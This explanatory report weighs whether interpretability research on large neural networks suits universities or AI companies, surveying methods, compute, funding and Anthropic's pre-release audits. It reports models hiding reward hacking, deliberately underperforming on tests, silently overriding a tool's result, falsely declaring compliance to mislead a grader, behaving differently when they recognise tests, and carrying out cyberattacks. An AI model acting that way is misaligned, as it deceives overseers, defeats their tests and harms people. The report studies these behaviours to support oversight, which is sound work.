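# Should interpretability research on large neural networks be done in universities or in AI companies?

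## What is interpretability research, and who does it?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mostly by examining the calculations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training process sets these numbers, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs look right. The engineers who ran the training can print out every number and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another. People work on this problem in universities, in the companies that build the largest models, and in some start-ups, charities and government bodies. They disagree about which of these places suits the work best, partly because not everyone has access to the models and partly because they differ on what sort of understanding the field should seek.

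### From Dallas to Austin

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds them using its own numbers and passes new lists to the next layer, until the final layer produces the next token of the answer. This simplified outline follows Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*. The layers' own numbers are called weights. The network learned them in training, and they stay the same for every question. The intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a question are called activations, and they differ from one question to another.

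The network could have produced the answer "Austin" in at least two ways. It may have stored the whole fact as a phrase it had met often enough, or it may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Nobody can tell which happened from the answer alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers looked inside the network and found the second process, in which something that stands for Dallas activates something that stands for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin.

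One tool for investigating this is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A lay guide from September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, gives a toy example with three neurons, which are units that each produce one activation. The researcher feeds the network text about cats in many contexts and averages the activations, getting, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Those numbers define a direction in a three-dimensional space. To test a new sentence, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number and adds the results. A sentence that produces [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.665 and one that produces [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035, so the first is probably the one about cats. A usable probe also needs examples without cats, to set the cut-off.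 In the Dallas case, a probe that detected "Texas" halfway through the network would support the two-step explanation, but only weakly, because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular activations to produce its answer. The researcher replaces some activations from one input with those from another and sees whether the behaviour changes. For example, a researcher can ask the network for the capital of the state containing Dallas, ask the same question about Oakland, and then copy the activations that seem to represent the state from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the later layers were relying on those activations. If it stays at Austin, either the researcher picked the wrong activations or the network didn't use Texas as an intermediate step.

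Both methods assume that the researcher already knows what to look for. Reading neurons one at a time would avoid this, and researchers tried it early on, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous case, a neuron in an image model, fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. The jargon for such a neuron is "polysemantic". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to get round the problem. It rewrites the activations as a few active "features" out of a very large set, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. In the common version, training minimises

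‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, f holds the strengths of the features, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once. A feature, in general, is a direction or unit inside a network that stands for a concept a person can recognise. Some are surprisingly fine-grained: Amodei mentions one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in conversations that had nothing to do with it.

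Sparse autoencoders have lost standing since then. Different teams that decomposed the same model got different features, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and the method generally did no better than simpler ones at practical jobs such as lie detection. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread early evidence that neurons were too mixed to interpret, and that they could study a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI language model, had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that knowing some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee of the complete picture. Which methods prove best is unsettled, and the outcome affects the cost of the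 research, since anyone who can read neurons directly has less need to train a second network.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons as the nodes V and weighted connections as the edges E. A circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that contains one coherent piece of computation. The chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a circuit. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes another, which Anthropic found when it gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The search for internal causal steps of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability.

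### Who can get at the numbers

All of these methods require activations, and researchers need a model's weights to compute activations freely. In this report, an AI company is a firm that trains frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The main examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose research arms are often called "industry labs". These firms keep their leading models closed, which means that the weights stay with the developer and outsiders see only the outputs. A professor with a subscription to Claude can read its answers to questions about Dallas but can't examine the Texas feature inside the model.

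The same professor can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, and run every experiment described above. The professor uses the open model as a stand-in for closed ones, hoping that the findings carry over. Another option is structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders run experiments on a model's internals without giving them the weights.

Developers do make exceptions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, none of them a university: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their staff may receive model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training data and time with OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

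### Two communities

People came to interpretability research by two routes. The older one is university research on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016, researchers there were publishing studies of how much linguistic structure networks had learned, mostly in LSTMs, an earlier type of network that reads text one word at a time. They used probes, looked at individual neurons, and argued about whether a correlation between an activation and a concept proved anything. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and by 2020 the association's main conference had a track for the subject. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is the source of this history and also the fullest account of the second route.

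Mechanistic interpretability started with Chris Olah, who studied image models at Google and then at OpenAI. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and colleagues published the Circuits thread, a series of online articles. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time for showing which pixels had most influenced an image classifier. The approach was new in computer vision. Several of the researchers then left for Anthropic and in 2021 began studying language models, which university researchers were already studying with much the same methods.

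Newcomers to this work often had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. Many came because they believed advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models would lower the risk. A training program called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became one of the main routes into the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where university researchers were unlikely to see them. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

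When the second group began submitting papers to academic conferences, members of the first publicly complained that it was rediscovering their results. Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in the older field, so they describe the dispute from that side, though they credit the newcomers with bringing energy and money. According to them, the label "mechanistic" spread because students wanted to do "mechanistic" work and funders wanted to pay for it, so researchers from the older field adopted the word too. It can now mean research that establishes causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, anything by people from the second group, or all interpretability work on language models.

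The two communities seem to have more varied motives than the shared goal of AI safety that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe. Saphra and Wiegreffe place scientific curiosity high among these motives. They expect that many mechanistic researchers would leave if the safety community lost faith in the approach, while others would continue.

### The field at the end of 2026

University work is spread over many small groups. David Bau leads a well-known one at Northeastern University, and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas run another at Harvard. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded BlackboxNLP, is at the Technion in Israel, and Mor Geva is at Tel Aviv University. Jacob Andreas is at MIT, and Ellie Pavlick is at Brown. Wiegreffe now has a group at the University of Maryland.

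Among the companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the most visible interpretability teams, and both have recently changed direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The paper's eight authors are a rough guide to the team's size. A year later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a run of incidents in which models misbehaved and someone had to find out why, and the growing ability of new models to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI also has an interpretability team. Amodei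 has urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's rivals, to spend more on interpretability.

The best-funded start-up is Goodfire, whose founding staff came partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), and in February 2026 it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By November, OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. No deal followed. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

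The non-profits include Transluce, which builds open tools for explaining AI systems; EleutherAI, which grew out of an online community of volunteers; and Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in a network during training. The British government has had an interpretability team in its AI Security Institute. These categories overlap a good deal. For example, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, co-founded Transluce.

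For headcounts the best available source is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey with an accompanying database, Shallow Review, that sorts the work by research agenda and not by employer. A selection:

| Line of work | Estimated full-time researchers | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (finding and testing circuits) | 100–200 | none given |
| Sparse coding (sparse autoencoders and relatives) | 50–100 | frontier labs, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving and others |
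| Monitoring concepts such as deception inside a model | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Geometry of representations | 10–50 | academic groups, Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| How structure develops in training | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) | 10–30 | academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |

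These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and adding up the column would count some people twice, since several names appear under more than one agenda. The reviewers also searched mainly through papers and forum posts on AI alignment, so they probably undercounted university researchers who study language models without calling it safety work. The figures are still good enough to give the field's order of magnitude, which is hundreds of people, perhaps somewhat more. A few funders appear repeatedly. The companies pay for their own teams and for some outside work, and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, is listed in many entries. Transluce has different backers, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

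Some people think interpretability research belongs in AI companies, because they have the frontier models and the computing power. Others think it belongs in universities, where researchers can choose their own questions and publish what they find. Probably the most common view is that the work should be divided, with universities doing basic science on open models and companies doing whatever needs a frontier model. Amodei runs an AI company but wants many more academics in the field, and he thinks they could study large parts of it without huge computing resources.

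## What do researchers inside AI companies have that others lack?

A researcher at Anthropic can compute the activations of any Claude model, including ones that the company hasn't released. They can also search the training text, train a copy of the model differently, get help from the engineers who built it, and take a worrying result to the people preparing the release. Hardly anyone outside the company can do these things. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, so the argument for doing this research in companies relies partly on evidence from one company.

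### The weights

By late 2023 Anthropic had shown that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a small, single-layer language model, but it was unclear whether they would work on a model that people paid for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, in the same version that customers were using. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

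The usual figure of more than 30 million features is too high, because about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and for security holes in code, but warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent lying without ever lying. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who later examined features of this kind more closely found many of them vaguer than their labels. The study still answered its main question by showing that the method could be run on a commercial model, and nobody outside Anthropic could have run it on that model.

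A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced chains of features, rather than single ones, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The Dallas and "rabbit" examples come from this study. The researchers trained a second network, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's own neurons. They kept the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, and added an error term wherever the second network's output differed from the original's. For any one prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each feature had driven the later ones and draw the result as a graph.

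The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped in the California features from the Oakland question, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so it was partly working out the answer and partly recalling it. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

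Both models were below the top of Anthropic's range. An open model of similar size might have taught the field as much, depending on how well findings carry over from open models to closed ones. But some questions are about Claude in particular, such as those in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). The researchers found a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active without the word appearing in the output. When asked, the model could report what these patterns contained and change them. It was worse at reporting on the rest of its activations. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Indian Express' *AI 'thinking' words it never says* (2026). A university group could look for similar patterns in an open model, but it couldn't find out whether Claude has them.

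### Training records, and the power to retrain

Researchers often need the training data, as well as the weights, to work out why training produced those weights. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, and Anthropic's staff wanted to know why before releasing the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they found out, using a new tool that turns activations into English.

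The tool consists of two language models, both built from copies of the one under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers then compare this error with the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

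1 − (average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the descriptions were no help, and 1 means perfect rebuilding. The versions in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable ones, the researchers began by training V on text from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point. This starting point is a weakness, because good rebuilding can't show that a description is right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when experimenters started the same method on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with deliberately implausible descriptions, the tool rebuilt the activations almost as well as before, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

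Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know that the tool's descriptions are sometimes false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. They found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens. So they use the descriptions to form guesses, then check them in some other way.

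In the Russian case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model had written a word of it. The user's message mentioned vodka, which might have been the trigger, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They looked at five such conversations, each with a different language, and in all five the descriptions kept referring to the language the model was about to use and almost never to any other foreign language. The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. That suggested a mistake in the training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this. An outsider with the weights could have made the same guess but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

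Companies can also retrain a model to have a known fault and test who can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a contest, an "auditing game". One group gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The group first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

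*AuditBench* (2026) describes a test in which four teams had to work out what was wrong with a model without being told. The three teams that succeeded could study samples of the training data, and the one that failed could not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to this data. Amodei instead points out that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

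Neel Nanda admires the experiment but calls its result a bit ambiguous as a comparison of methods. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team using only black-box methods, which rely on inputs and outputs, came second. If the tools had been decisive, both interpretability teams should have beaten the black-box team. With only four teams, the order could also reflect who was on each team. So the game is weak evidence for interpretability tools and rather better evidence for access to training data, which is another thing companies have that most outsiders don't. Weights matter in other games, such as one by Taylor and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench*, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability.

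Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the task with an AI agent as the auditor. They gave it different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, a search of the training data, a sparse autoencoder and their own tool for describing the model's activations. Agents with the description tool could find the root cause without the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any combination. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of a biased reward model.

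The auditors had some help in getting this result, which weakens it as an answer to the ambiguity. The researchers trained the description tool on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located a relevant feature there. When they trained it on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals counted towards success. That seems reasonable, since the old rules had favoured evidence from the training data, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

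### Engineers

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27, and the study of Opus 4.6 has 20. These counts don't include everyone who contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also thank the teams that trained the Claude models and the team that kept the computing cluster running.

Much of the work is engineering that doesn't fit easily into one student's thesis. Before training their largest autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues trained a long series of smaller ones to measure how the training error fell as they used more computing power. The error followed a power law, so they could estimate how many features and training steps to use for a given amount of computing power. Anthropic didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't work out what the project would have cost them.

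At least one public figure shows how much compute the newer method needs. The main training stage on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the method may need a prohibitive amount of compute for frontier models. Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing every token in a conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and the conversations auditors care about are often longer.

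The idea didn't need a large company. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a researcher named Chalnev separately arrived at nearly the same design. Anthropic's contribution was getting it to run on Opus 4.6. This work is the advantage that companies can most easily share. Anthropic released its training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind released what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. University groups short of computing power can use these tools without paying to build them, though they can't apply them to Claude.

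### From a finding to a release

Amodei wants interpretability to work like a medical scan. Before releasing a model, a company would examine its internals for signs of deception, power-seeking and other faults, train it further to correct any it found, and then examine it again. In 2025 Amodei described this as a long-run aspiration and the auditing game as practice for it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

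In 2026 the company was using its tools to audit models before release. The Russian answers came up during the audit of Opus 4.6, as did a stranger problem that automated tests had found. The model sometimes ignored the output of a software tool when the output was surprising. In one test the researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

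The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the calculator and had then relied on its own figure. The researchers checked this with the kind of graph that Lindsey and colleagues had used on Haiku, and the graph supported it. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. This reading is plausible, but it rests on the timing of a few words from a tool known to invent details.

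The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a more worrying case, which Anthropic included in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The instructions for one training task ruled out macros, which are stored sets of commands. The model used a macro anyway and put a line in its program declaring that it hadn't. Anyone reading the program could have caught the false declaration. The descriptions added a motive that didn't appear in what the model wrote. They referred to someone grading the task and presented the line as a trick to mislead that person.

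Auditors have a more general reason to look inside a model. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users, which makes a good score less meaningful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this awareness in 16 of the tests from Anthropic's system cards. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. For comparison, they did the same with real conversations, including Anthropic staff's own coding sessions, where the rate was 4%. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned being in a test.

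Nobody can observe directly whether the model had recognised the tests, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. When they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were too small to mean much. When they altered the activations to strengthen or weaken the model's representation of being tested, the rate rose or fell accordingly. The measure did badly on one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer. There the model wrote openly about being in a test more often than the descriptions showed that it recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that asking the model afterwards or using probes might work. But the comparison with real conversations depended on user data that Anthropic has and university researchers generally don't.

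These audits produced diagnoses that informed release decisions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe any case in which a finding made Anthropic delay or cancel a release, so the evidence doesn't yet show that interpretability changes those decisions. The 2027 goal also looks distant because the most useful new tool makes false claims at a substantial rate.

The use of interpretability after a model's release has also grown. By December 2026, Lindsey was describing investigations into cyberattacks that Claude had carried out against real people and systems, and into an incident during cybersecurity testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted. Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer substitute for this evidence, at Anthropic and elsewhere. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written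 reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What about the problems that behavioural tests can find?

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability and thinks highly of it, described a case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) in which a company had the weights, the training records and the engineers, and apparently didn't need interpretability. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. People noticed because of how the model behaved. OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions given to the model. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for sycophancy, and examining the activations neither gave a warning nor helped with the fix. Potts concluded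 that the field still had no success story of this kind.

The 2026 audits partly supply what Potts found missing in the GPT-4o story. In the Russian case, evidence from inside a commercial model led researchers to the flaw in its training data. But people had already noticed the foreign replies without looking inside the model, and a careful search of the training data might have turned up the mismatched examples without that evidence. The calculator case has the same limitation, since behavioural tests found the problem first. The description tool is also not mechanistic in Potts's sense. Its inventors call it a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

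The work on test awareness is a better reply. In seven of the tests, the model's writing gave no sign that it had recognised a test, so reading the output would not have raised concern. If the measure is sound, Anthropic learned something before release about how far to trust its own behavioural tests. Preventing a harm that behavioural tests had missed would settle the matter, but this work falls short of that.

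If asked in 2025 to judge the risk of a particular model, Potts would have put most of the effort into large teams trying to make it misbehave, but would also have invested in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought in September 2026 that this time was close. Hubinger wrote, in remarks quoted by Axios, that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

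## How much can universities do with open models and shared computers?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, but running it is harder. At the usual two bytes per weight, the weights take up 810 gigabytes of memory. Large models run on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once, and a common high-end GPU holds 80 gigabytes. A lab therefore needs at least eleven of them (810 ÷ 80 ≈ 10.1) just to load the model. Experiments need more memory for the activations and often for gradients, which measure how much the answer would shift if each activation changed slightly. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory the weights need, but it would also alter the network slightly, which is a problem when the network itself is being studied.

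### What a university lab has

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines what 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 reported about their hardware. The median paper used four GPUs. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a count used nine or more, and the median paper's best GPU had about 48 gigabytes of memory. Four of those GPUs hold 192 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

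Universities are probably somewhat worse off than these medians suggest, because the sample includes papers from companies. Papers with an industry author reported about 85% more computing capacity than others from the same year, conference and topic. But published GPU counts tend to be too low. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs, and then asked authors how many they had used. In 46% of the 140 papers where they could compare the two numbers, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Some had left out failed or extra experiments.

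Both studies rely on papers, whereas *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics directly. The survey is small and getting old (50 researchers at 35 institutions, in April 2024), and participants were recruited by word of mouth and on social media, but the answers agree with the other figures. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some waited two or three days for a turn, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. The most serious limit for studying Llama 3.1 405B was that 41% had no way to run one job across several machines. A standard server holds eight GPUs, which is too few to load the model, so those researchers couldn't load it even if their university owned a hundred GPUs.

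The gap in computing capacity between universities and industry is growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) put the annual growth of computing clusters at 18% in universities and 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity doubles about every four years and industrial capacity about every 14 months.

It is less clear how much good research this prevents. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power had 84–90% of the total capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. This is a correlation across all language research, and the data leave out experiments that nobody attempted for lack of hardware. An older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who used the most computing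 power worried most about getting it, so the severity of the shortage depends heavily on what someone is trying to do.

### Cheap experiments and expensive ones

Most interpretability research starts with a model someone else has paid to train, so it is cheaper than much of machine learning. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a desktop GPU that cost about $1,300 in 2024. To train a probe, researchers run a few thousand sentences through the model once. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 activations at a given layer, so the probe needs only 4,096 weights and a cut-off. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, takes hardly more computation than running the model normally.

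Patching takes more compute because researchers usually don't know where to patch. For a 20-token question and a model with 32 layers, trying every token at every layer takes 640 patched runs. But *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that one patch on 32 prompts at once took about a third of a second with Llama 3.1 8B, on a machine with four high-end GPUs. At that speed, the full search would take under four minutes.

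Training a large sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power. An autoencoder with m features, trained on lists of n activations, has roughly 2mn weights, half to detect the features and half to rebuild the activations from them. With 100,000 features and n = 4,096, it has about 0.8 billion weights, which a university group can manage. With the same n and 34 million features, the number in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, it would have about 279 billion, some 35 times as many as the 8-billion-weight model. The autoencoder also has to be trained on activations from a great deal of text before its features are useful.

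The newer tool that describes activations in English also takes a lot of computing power to train. The main training stage for a 27-billion-weight model would take six days on four GPUs of the kind Anthropic used, but four probably wouldn't have enough memory, because training needs several extra numbers for every weight in both copies of the model.

Amodei said that academics could work on many parts of the field without huge resources. This is about right for probes, patching and steering on small models, but less so for the methods Anthropic used in its 2026 audits.

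### The models that researchers choose

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked whether interpretability researchers were keeping up with the models available to them. Of the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field, they selected the 184 that ran experiments on open-weight models of the modern type. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

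Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much better open models existed by then. In 2019–2020 the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware and engineering account for a good part of this. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights. The explanation seems plausible, but the survey can't show whether researchers choose small models because they have to or because it's convenient. Small models are quicker to work with, and a newcomer can compare results with a large body of earlier work. The sample also comes from a single review and stops in 2024. It leaves out research on closed models, including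 Anthropic's, so it describes only the part of the field that depends on open weights. A later poster abstract, *NDIF: An Open Tool Ecosystem for Probing Representations and Circuits in Deep Learning Models*, gives the gap between studied and frontier models as 40% on MMLU, but it uses the same 184 papers, so it adds no new evidence.

### One loaded model, many users

David Bau's group at Northeastern University built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to get around the hardware problem. NDIF loads a large open model once, on a publicly funded computer at the University of Illinois, and lets many researchers experiment on that copy. They write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, the software most researchers already use for neural networks.

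Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate NNsight with a patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment uses two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Without intervention, the model completes the second with "Paris". One line of code copies the activations that an early layer outputs at the last token of "Colosseum" over those at the last token of "Louvre". Another line saves the model's final output.

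Nothing has run yet. The researcher's own computer holds only an outline of the model, with the shape of each layer and none of the weights. NNsight records the instructions as an "intervention graph". The model's normal calculation is already a graph, C = (V, A, E), in which V contains the values, A the operations and E the arrows between them. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows join it to the first:

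getters ⊆ V × A′ and setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value out of the model and into the experiment, here the activations for "Colosseum". A setter carries a value back into the model, where it replaces the activations for "Louvre". The combined graph must contain no loops, so an experiment can't change an early step using a value that depends on that change.

If the researcher adds the setting "remote=True", NNsight sends the graph as a small text file to NDIF, whose server already has the model in memory. A very large model is spread over many GPUs, each with a slice of the weights, and each GPU receives the whole graph. The GPUs run the model up to the chosen layer, put the slices of the activations together, make the copy, divide the result up again and continue the run. The server sends back only what the researcher asked to save, in this case the model's scores for each possible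 next token. "Rome" now has the highest score.

This shows that the copied activations affect which city the model names, but not that the model had already retrieved "Rome" by that layer. The activations might only identify the building, with later layers retrieving the city. To tell which is happening, the researcher would have to patch other layers and tokens, which a shared server makes easy.

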